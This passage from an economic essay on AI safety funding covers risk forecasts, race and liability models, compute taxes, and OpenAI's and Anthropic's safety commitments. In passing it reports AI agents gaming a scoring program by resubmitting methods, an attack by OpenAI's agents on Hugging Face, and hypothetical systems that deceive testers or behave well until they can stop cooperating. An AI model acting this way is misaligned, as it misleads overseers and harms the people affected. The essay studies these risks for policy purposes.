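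It is unclear which group to trust more, because nobody has tested superforecasters on questions that take 80 years to settle. The institute instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have scored well only because they know one another's views. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which came out a month after the tournament closed.

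In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow, and 5 and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore favour a smaller budget while being just as worried about powerful AI as someone who expects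 fast progress.

The highest estimates come from individuals who volunteer them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, then put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who said about 50 percent without giving a date. These people know the technology well, but they are not a representative sample, and colleagues who see little danger have less reason to speak up. Hubinger's estimate covers the same ten years as Jones's central case, so the two can be compared.

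Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a more recent survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. Thirty percent found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. The survey adds little because "very plausible" does not translate into a probability and "major risk" does not necessarily mean extinction.

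### From estimates of the risk to budgets

Jones's model uses a ten-year risk, so the table below spreads each estimate evenly over the years it covers and treats undated estimates as covering a century. The other columns give the benefit from the first dollar of spending under his central assumptions. If that benefit is less than one dollar, the best budget is zero. "As published" keeps his mix of years and decades, and "matching units" corrects it. The last column also assumes that spending reduces risk 30 times as effectively, which is roughly the cautious rate that Shulman and Thornley use for their package against catastrophes.

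| Estimate of the risk | Risk per decade | As published | Matching units | Matching units, money works 30 times as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.61 |
| AI experts, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | $1.60 | $0.16 | $4.80 |
| AI researchers, 2023: 5%, undated | 0.5% | $2.08 | $0.21 | $6.20 |
| AI researchers, 2024: 10%, undated | 1% | $4.16 | $0.42 | $12.50 |
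| Worried experts: 20% by 2100 | 2.6% | $10.80 | $1.08 | $32 |
| Hubinger, 2026: 10% within a decade | 10% | $42 | $4.16 | $125 |

With the published threshold of about 0.24 percent, a government that trusted the superforecasters would spend nothing, while one that trusted the AI experts from the same tournament would spend about 5 percent of GDP. Only the two highest risk estimates exceed the corrected threshold of about 2.4 percent. Under the other four, even a planner acting for everyone would spend nothing, so a small budget could be explained without a market failure.

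This explanation depends as much on Jones's assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk as on the size of the risk. If spending is 30 times as effective as he assumes, every risk estimate except the superforecasters' justifies some spending.

The table understates the risk in two ways. First, it omits deaths in catastrophes that most of humanity survives, although the person in Jones's model wants to avoid those deaths too. The superforecasters gave a 2.13 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Counting those deaths raises each person's risk per decade from 0.05 percent to between 0.07 and 0.27 percent, depending on how many people such a catastrophe kills. That could just exceed the published threshold but is still far below the corrected one.

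The table also uses medians, which are unaffected by how high the highest estimates are. If every researcher's estimate is equally credible, a cost-benefit analysis should use the mean. The mean in the 2024 survey is 18.3 percent, which raises the return on the first dollar from 42 cents to 76 cents in matching units.

None of these surveys was designed to sample the legislators and company boards who set budgets, so the answers don't show what those people believe.

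### What people say they want

Most AI researchers want more safety research, including many who think the risk is small. In 2023, 70 percent of those surveyed said society should give it higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. Portfolio reports 72 percent for the latest edition of the survey. The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023, so a change in the median can't explain the growing support.

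The question did not cover what anyone should give up in return. It defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, and half of the 2023 respondents saw an example about bias. Grace and colleagues also asked about the worry that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. More than half of the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

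Participants in the 2022 tournament had to divide an additional 10,000 dollars among existential risks, and both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, they also divided 50 billion dollars in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophes, and the superforecasters put nuclear war first. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total. This is the best survey evidence of underfunding, because it comes from people who consider the danger small. But participants could only choose among existential risks, so their answers do not show that AI safety should get money that now goes to hospitals or stays with taxpayers.

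Researchers agree much less about slowing AI down. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34 percent said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent said slower progress, and 29 percent said the current speed.

Americans in general seem more cautious. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 83 percent supported regulating AI development or slowing it down, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. This percentage doesn't measure how much people would pay. To measure that, a survey would have to offer respondents a particular reduction in risk at a particular price. One percent of GDP, the minimum that Jones considers justified in most scenarios, would cost about 850 dollars a year for every American, and people who want regulation may not be willing to pay that much.

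### What stands in for a measurement

To estimate how spending changes the risk of extinction, researchers have to rely on expert judgement, signs of whether the field can use more money, and the results of individual projects. They can't measure the effect directly because that would require comparing many worlds with different safety budgets.

Two research groups at MIT published the most relevant expert survey in June 2026. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, revising their answers after seeing how others had reasoned. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that with cost-effective countermeasures, only 5 stayed above 10 percent, but none fell below 5 percent. The study's definition of catastrophe includes a financial loss of 100 billion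 dollars, though, so the answers are a poor guide to how far money reduces the risk of extinction.

Hiring limits how much money the field can use quickly. At 250,000 dollars per person, a budget of 1 percent of American GDP would employ about 1.2 million people. The field has around 1,400, and if it kept growing by 40 percent a year, it would need 20 years to reach that size, twice as long as Jones's central case allows. There are also too few established AI researchers to fill the positions. For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to just under 20,000 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. Employing all of them on safety would cost about 5 billion dollars a year, less than 2 percent of that budget.

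Donations already seem to be growing faster than the field. Specialised donors gave about $500,000 per worker in 2025 and expect to give about $1.3 million per worker in 2026. Not all of that money pays for current work, but if good projects lacked only funding, the number of people working on them should soon rise much faster than before. A funder's list of strong proposals it had to turn down would also be evidence that the field could use more money, although it wouldn't show how much those projects would reduce the risk.

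### Paying machines to do safety research

The hiring limit would matter less if money could buy research directly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), hallucination and taking harmful actions to gain power. For each behaviour, five AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

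The agents worked for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and submitted the result to a separate program for scoring. It could then see what the other agents had tried and build on their work. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so moving a model from 60 to 80 percent on a test counted as one half. Agents had to improve the model on three to five tests, and failing to improve on any one of them reduced the total score to zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

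For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods also kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a further check.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the best agent method outscored the best human idea, after the agents had run for an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, while the researchers were paid 150 dollars an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours therefore costs about 130 dollars, less than a researcher's pay for one hour, excluding the cost of the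 chips used to train the models.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the researchers' and agents' results as directly comparable, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. They also excluded the 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs in which they caught agents cheating, for instance by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

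The agents' scores rose as they spent more time, so the experiment shows returns to spending, at least on test results. If all safety research became 37 times as cheap, which is the ratio between the two hourly rates, the first dollar in Jones's central case would return about 16 dollars in matching units instead of 42 cents. The best budget would rise from zero to about 1 percent of GDP. But the experiment gives no reason to expect the same saving elsewhere, and a better test score does not measure how much the risk of extinction has fallen. Cheaper research also wouldn't reduce any part of the risk that research can't affect.

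The tasks suited automation because tests could show whether a method worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to check this way. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly conclude that a dangerous system was safe. Spending on such work could do more harm than good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks differ in this respect, and say they chose these behaviours partly because it is safer to automate work that can be tested.

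Companies have commercial reasons to fix several of the ten behaviours, because customers don't want a product that invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a document. So the experiment is weaker evidence about research that nobody can sell.

### Safety research that makes AI more powerful

Some safety research also advances capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did when it made chatbots good enough to sell. Automated research could do the same. The agents in the Anthropic study looked for training methods that raised safety scores, but a company could have similar agents look for methods that raise scores on a programming test instead.

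People who work on AI risk disagree about which projects have helped, and some accuse others in the field of having made matters worse. In Jones's model, more spending never raises the risk. If each dollar in a fifth of a safety budget raised the risk as much as each of the other dollars lowered it, the whole budget would do only three-fifths as much good as the model predicts. If the harmful share passed one half, cutting the budget would make people safer.

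### Saving lives through global health

Even if safety research works, the same money might save more lives through the charities that GiveWell recommends. They save a life for about 5,000 dollars, which is less than any of the following estimates for AI safety. In Jones's central case, the first dollars spent on AI safety save lives at about 1 million dollars each, counting everyone in the world. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion people, Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 80,000 dollars per life saved on their cautious assumption and 16,000 on their best guess.

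The cost of saving a life could not stay at 5,000 dollars if very large sums were spent, however. At that price, spending 1 percent of American GDP would save 58 million lives a year, nearly as many as the number of people who die worldwide each year. The cheapest opportunities would run out long before anyone had spent that much.

This reply is less persuasive for today's budgets. The 1.8 billion dollars that donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026 could save about 360,000 lives if spent on global health instead. To save as many lives on average, the AI safety grants would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by about 1 in 22,000. That is about 1/2,200 of the total risk if the risk is 10 percent, but more than 1 percent of it if the risk is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters think.

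Longtermists can reply that the count of 8 billion lives leaves out future generations, but that omission matters little to someone who cares only about people who already exist.

Governments can reply that the same comparison would rule out most of their other safety rules, since American agencies accept rules that cost up to about 10 million dollars per life saved. To be consistent, a government that spends this much per life on safer roads should be willing to do the same for safer AI, provided the evidence of benefit is as good. Private donors can't use this defence because they can spend their money in any country.

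## Models of incentives: why developers would spend too little

Lashkari asked whether private decisions about AI are inefficient. Answering that question requires a model of several decision-makers with their own interests. Economists have built such models around four problems: safety is a public good, rivals can copy safety research, developers race one another, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. All four lower private spending below the optimum, though by very different amounts, while customer demand for reliable products raises it.

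### One dollar divided among 340 million people

In Jones's central case, the first dollar spent on safety returns about 4 dollars to Americans as a group. With matching units, the model gives that return only if the risk of extinction is 10 percent instead of 1 percent, so the figures here assume 10 percent. Divided among 340 million people, 4 dollars is about a hundred-millionth of a dollar each. A selfish person would have to value his own life at about 550 trillion dollars before it made sense to give the first dollar.

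A large company has a stronger reason to fund safety research, but still a weak one. Suppose its shares are worth $1 trillion, which extinction would wipe out, and its 5,000 employees each value their remaining life at $7.5 million. Together the owners and employees have a little over $1 trillion at stake, nearly all of it the owners'. The first dollar spent on safety research would return them about a fifth of a cent, so the research would have to be about 500 times as effective before the company would fund it for its own protection.

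Jones calls the outcome without intervention "almost certainly Pareto inefficient", meaning that another arrangement would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The arithmetic supports this claim if the risk is 10 percent. At his own figure of 1 percent, the first dollar spent returns only 42 cents to the whole country when costs and benefits are measured in the same units. A selfish individual and a benevolent government would then both spend nothing, so there would be no market failure to correct.

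People are also less selfish than the calculation assumes. If everyone gave only to protect themselves, donations would be close to zero, but donors expect to give $1.8 billion in 2026.

### Research that rivals can use

Safety findings, like most research results, spill over to competitors, and economists have measured the size of such spillovers. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) concluded that the best level of research spending for the United States was at least two to four times the actual level. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) found that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it.

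Factors of two to four are much too small to explain the gap in AI safety. Four times what donors expect to give in 2026 is 7.2 billion dollars, about 0.025 percent of American GDP. If ordinary spillovers were the only problem, the usual remedies of tax credits and public grants would bring spending close to the optimum, which would be a few billion dollars.

To see how much of the shortfall comes from spillovers to rivals, suppose five companies worth 1 trillion dollars each form a consortium and share all their safety research, so that none of it spills over to an outside rival. The first dollar they spend on it still returns only about 1 cent to the five companies together, compared with 4 dollars to the country. The consortium ignores nearly all the benefit because it goes to people who don't own shares in the companies or work for them.

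Developers also have an unusual incentive to publish research on extinction risks. A car maker would rather keep a better engine secret, but a developer who fears a rival's AI wants the rival to have the best safety methods. So in these models, companies have little reason to do the research but a good reason to share what they have. When safety work mainly improves the product, companies have the usual commercial reason to keep it secret.

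### Why teams that fear disaster still cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) gave the standard model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

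A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Every team in this model knows the risk exactly and wants to avoid it. But a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning, and the team weighs that gain against only its own loss from a disaster. The table gives the winner's safety level in equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The percentages are the chances of disaster these formulas give when μ is 1.

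| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(ne) | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | c/(1 + e(n − 1)) | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | Δ/e | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Here n is the number of teams, and Δ is the leader's advantage over the runner-up. The formula in the last row is the easiest to derive. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up stays back only if es is no greater than Δ, so the leader will be overtaken if it chooses a safety level above Δ/e. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes large risks, however much it fears disaster.

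The race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them. Risk is also lowest in every column when teams know nobody's capability, but this result does not hold in all later models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that related work from 2022 found that revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

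A laboratory that thinks its rivals are careless will see little value in their winning, which has the same effect as a high e (enmity), even if it doesn't hate them. Gilson quotes Jones as saying that a laboratory might justify racing on the grounds that it may at least be safer than the others. Several laboratories can believe this at once, though they can't all be right.

Teams in the Armstrong model give up speed for safety, so a donation to a team's safety budget would change nothing unless it let the team be safe without falling behind. Research that halved the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety would double the chosen level of safety in all three rows, up to the maximum of 1. For two bitter rivals who know neither team's capability, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent to zero.

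### Splitting compute between safety and winning

Jensen and colleagues bring money into the race. Each developer buys computing power at a price r and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B · X_p^β and s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute that go to performance and safety. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, while α and β give the percentage gain from 1 percent more compute. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as it gets more powerful. (In the growth models, θ instead stands for risk aversion.) A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. An s of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. The prize for winning is worth 1, and each developer loses d if any developer causes a disaster.

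Jensen and colleagues solve the model by computer, but for two identical developers their equations also give the split of compute directly:

X_p/X_s = (β/α) · [(1 + s)/(2 + 4d) − θ].

In this example, α = β and θ = 0, so safety gets no harder as systems improve, and each developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. Developers who would lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0) put 17 percent of their compute into safety. The share rises to 38 percent if they would also lose a company worth as much as the prize (d = 1), and to 81 percent if they bore losses ten times as large as the prize.

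In this model, a developer's own losses do make it more careful, because its own spending changes the chance that the disaster happens. In the *Strategic Preemption* model, by contrast, a shared disaster cancelled out of each developer's choice of when to deploy.

The model probably overstates how much compute goes to waste. In the model, the prize is the same however good the winning system is, so two identical developers who both doubled their performance would have the same chance of winning as before and gain nothing. Real customers benefit from better AI, so a planner who cared about them would still pay for some performance.

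Two models from 2026 treat the developers' choice differently. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, as Gan describes it, each firm decides once how much to put into speed and how much into safety, and a planner can make the same decision for all of them. The difference between the planner's answer and the firms' is the market failure, a comparison that Jones's spending model lacks. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), the race runs continuously against a safety threshold that the developers do not set, and the developers choose their pace. If they can see one another's pace, they might slow down together and speed up again only if somebody cheats, which they could not do if they each made a single, simultaneous choice.

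None of these models shows how strong the pressure is in the actual industry, because the results depend heavily on enmity and θ, which nobody has measured. The models do establish that even honest, well-informed developers who fear disaster can choose a level of safety that they would all like to raise together.

### A company cannot lose more than it owns

Courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, which should give companies a reason to be careful. That reason weakens when the damages exceed what a company can pay. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people who cannot pay the full damages have too little reason to take care or buy insurance. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies the same point to AI companies and notes that victims bear the losses a company cannot cover. It adds that racing to market makes the problem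 worse, because the first company to get there may win a disproportionate share.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, a policy proposal, gives the example of an AI company with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 5 trillion dollars. The expected loss is 500 million dollars, but the company can lose at most 400 billion, so its own expected loss is only 40 million. It would choose to spend 13.3 million on safety, which reduces its own expected loss to 8.7 million. These numbers fit a curve on which each additional 20 million dollars of safety spending cuts the remaining risk by 90 percent.

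The proposal puts the remaining risk to society at 122 million dollars. That figure is the sum of the remaining expected loss on that curve, about 109 million, and the 13.3 million the company spends. The best spending level for society would be 35 million. The company ignores 92 percent of the expected loss but still spends 38 percent of the best amount, because the first few million dollars bring most of the reduction in expected loss.

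The size of the shortfall depends mainly on the price of safety. The table applies the same type of curve to three prices and adds a disaster that kills every American, with each life valued at $7.5 million. The chance of disaster starts at 1 in 10,000 in every case.

| Price of cutting the risk to a tenth | Company's choice | Best for society, $5tn loss | Best for society, death of all Americans |
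|---|---|---|---|
| $20M | $13M | $35M | $89M |
| $200M | $0 | $152M | $694M |
| $20bn | $0 | $0 | $29bn |

If safety is cheap, the company buys a fair amount of it even though it ignores almost all the harm. The harm from the death of all Americans is about 6,400 times the most the company can lose, yet in the first row the optimal budget is only seven times what the company spends. If safety is expensive, the company buys none, so the shortfall is the entire optimal budget. A large gap between private and optimal spending therefore requires both enormous harm and costly precautions. How costly they are again depends on how much risk a dollar removes.

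Liability law can't help much with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The owners would lose their company anyway, so the threat of damages gives them no extra reason to be careful. The law has more effect on disasters that bankrupt a company but leave survivors. In those cases, requiring developers to hold more capital or insurance could restore the missing incentive. But insurers have limited capital too, and none could cover a loss of $5 trillion.

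### What customers, insurers and employees will pay for

The first argument that markets reward safety is that customers will choose safer products. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* gives two conflicting examples from the car industry. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 and gained no advantage over its competitors. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his executive Robert McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, let other manufacturers use the design, and built one of the industry's best-known brands on its reputation for safety.

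Volvo's success shows that safety can sell when it protects the buyer, as a seat belt does. The closest equivalent in AI is a system that does not invent facts or leak a customer's documents. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In their model, this corresponds to a low or even negative θ, where improving a system's performance also makes safety easier to achieve. A company in that position faces little conflict between safety and winning.

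Concern for their reputation also gives companies a reason to prevent some harms to outsiders. *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a level of safety spending that companies settle at for commercial reasons, and a second equilibrium that depends on how aware people are of the risk and mainly affects what governments do. According to the post, both have become far more important since the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and similar incidents. Such an incident can drive away a company's customers and attract regulators, so even a company that cared only about profit would spend something to prevent the next one.

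The post also argues that outsiders who do the same kind of safety work as AI companies usually change little, because they partly replace work the companies would have done anyway. More ambitious research and policy advocacy are more likely to make a difference. If that is right, donors should avoid funding work that companies have a good commercial reason to pay for.

Owners and employees also want to live, and they have much more influence over their own AI than over extinction risk in general. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance that a developer's system kills everyone by 1 in 10,000. If the company's owners and employees have 1 trillion dollars at stake, the precaution is worth about 100 million dollars to them. They would buy it for 50 million without any law or subsidy, but not for 1 billion, even though it would be worth about 255 billion to Americans as a whole. If they expected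 a less careful rival to cause the same disaster anyway, they would consider it a waste even at 50 million.

These private motives cover the kinds of safety work very unevenly.

| Safety work | Private reason to pay for it | What that reason leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers and resistance to hidden instructions | Customers leave if the product fails them | Little |
| Blocking help with weapons | Lawsuits, bad publicity and new laws | Harm beyond what the company can pay |
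| Keeping AI agents contained | Victims can sue, and incidents scare customers | Failures that nobody detects |
| Aligning systems far more capable than those on sale | The owners' and employees' own survival | Everybody else's survival |
| Theory and methods mainly useful to others | Almost none | Nearly the whole benefit |

Customers can reward only what they can observe. They soon notice if a chatbot makes up court cases. But a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop cooperating looks like an excellent product until then, so its developer gets no warning from the market and has no market incentive to look for the problem.

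Small accidents would give developers more incentive to spend on safety if they came before large ones and had the same causes. A developer that loses business over a minor escape has a reason to study containment, and some of what it learns might apply to a much more dangerous system. This is the most plausible way for commercial incentives to fund protection against catastrophe, and it depends on people noticing the early failures.

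### Taxes when developers disagree about the risk

The usual remedy for an externality is to tax it. According to Gan's summary, Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles showed in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that taxes are not enough when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

Suppose a law made the company liable for the full 5 trillion dollars and guaranteed that it could pay. A developer who accepts that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 would spend the optimal 35 million dollars. A second developer, who thinks the chance is 1 in 10 million, would expect to pay only 500,000 dollars in damages and would spend nothing. The liability would have to be a thousand times as large to make the second developer spend 35 million dollars, and the first would then spend 95 million. A rule that required a minimum amount of testing would bind both developers, but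 the regulator would need to know how much testing is enough.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI. The tax would raise money for safety research, but it would also make compute more expensive, which could increase or reduce safety.

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. (Their introduction reverses the condition, but the formula and the abstract agree.) The condition is needed because more expensive compute reduces both kinds of work. If α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles all its compute, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). With θ = 2, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, so cheaper compute makes disaster more likely. With θ = 0, the odds rise to almost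 13 to 1, so taxing compute would make disaster more likely.

There is little evidence about which case applies. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, which suggests that safety can keep up with capability. But that finding concerns harmful answers from chatbots, and the difficulty of making a system safe may grow much faster if the system could deceive the people testing it.

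The revenue could matter more than the higher price. Take two developers with θ = 0 who each have 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, so there is an 81 percent chance that neither causes one. In the model, a 10 percent rise in the price of compute lowers this chance to 80.4 percent. Suppose the government spends the revenue on research that doubles A, the productivity of safety work. Each developer would then buy about a third less compute for safety, because it needs less, and shift its effort slightly towards performance. Its odds would improve to about 15 to 1, rather than the 18 to 1 it would reach if it kept spending as before, and the chance that neither causes a disaster would rise to roughly 88 percent. In this example, public research partly replaces private effort but keeps most of its benefit.

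A GPU tax could raise a large sum by the field's standards. If half of the 725 billion dollars that the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026 were spent on AI chips, a 10 percent tax would raise 36 billion dollars, or 20 times what donors expect to give. Raising 1 percent of American GDP would take an 80 percent tax, even if the tax didn't lead companies to buy fewer chips.

### Subsidising one developer

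A government or cloud company could give one developer cheaper compute instead of charging everyone more. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to certainty. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, which lets it concentrate on safety. This depends on the prize being fixed. If the leader also wants a more powerful system for its own sake, it may use the cheap compute to build one.

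A moderate subsidy can do harm. If θ is high, subsidising nobody may be best, and a subsidy that brings a weaker developer level with the leader intensifies the race. Subsidising the more careful developer can also backfire. If two developers differ only in how much they fear disaster, subsidising the fearful one can push the reckless one to cut corners to keep up. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the reckless developer was safer, because it could then relax while its careful rival gave up less safety to compete.

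The advice is clearer when the two developers disagree strongly about how hard safety is and only the winner can cause a disaster. In that case, subsidising the developer who thinks safety is hard is better than subsidising the one who thinks it is trivially easy. Jensen and colleagues drew these conclusions from solving the model at many chosen settings, and they describe them as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results.

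### Whose compute should go to safety?

Developers could do more safety research without new money by moving compute they already own. Gan asks who should give up that compute. In his model, a regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe during an 18-month period in which AI takes over its own improvement. The regulator limits how much service customers can lose and allows no capability to arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay represents the risk that a rival could overtake the laboratory.

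Taking compute from customers does not slow capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also keeps the laboratory at each dangerous level for longer. Customers lose in both cases. In the first they lose compute directly, and in the second they wait longer for better models and for the time when research no longer needs its chips. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research slows it by only 29 percent.

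In Gan's baseline, taking the compute from customers loses less value than taking it from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the dangerous period ends. If they would receive less, some should also come from capability research. But if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of the compute, taking it from there loses less value, regardless of how much customers could use later. By this reckoning, the laboratory whose accounts put at least 73 percent of compute spending outside paying customers should take compute from capability research.

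Either way, the model predicts a large benefit for a modest sacrifice. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the period, and the laboratory does more of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. These figures depend on a scenario Gan built from other people's judgements about risk, and on an assumed rate at which compute produces safety knowledge.

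The model has one laboratory and a regulator who can dictate how the laboratory uses its chips. Gan notes that cloud providers can already tell whether a customer is training an AI model or running one, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. A rule that reserves compute for customers would therefore be easier to enforce than one that reserves it for safety research.

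## Observation of AI companies: what they have promised and given up for safety

The race and liability models predict that companies will spend too little on safety, especially when it is expensive. Most of the evidence on how companies actually behave comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it only partly fits this prediction. OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing power it had promised for long-term safety research, and Anthropic promised to pause but withdrew the promise before it came due. Yet in 2026 both companies slowed their work several times without waiting for rivals to do the same, usually after something had gone wrong.

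### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its managers routinely refused the team's requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.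 His sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, the promised share of the company's computing would fall after three years from 20 percent to 2.5 percent on the most generous reading, and from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent on the second. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so the amount one team received may understate the total.

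The team's research on systems that did not yet exist had no paying customers, and it had to compete for chips with products that did. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is what the incentive models predict, but Kahn's article supports two other explanations. Most of his sources said the shortage became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the team lost its most powerful advocate, though one said the shortage had existed from the start. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, stressed tests of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. If they meant it, they may have disagreed with the team about whether its research would work.

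### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, from September 2023, the company would pause, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is direct evidence that rivalry, or the expectation of it, changed a written safety commitment.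 Anthropic added that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before a rival had forced it to choose.

News reports often summarise the new policy as a refusal to pause without a significant lead. The policy is more complicated than that:

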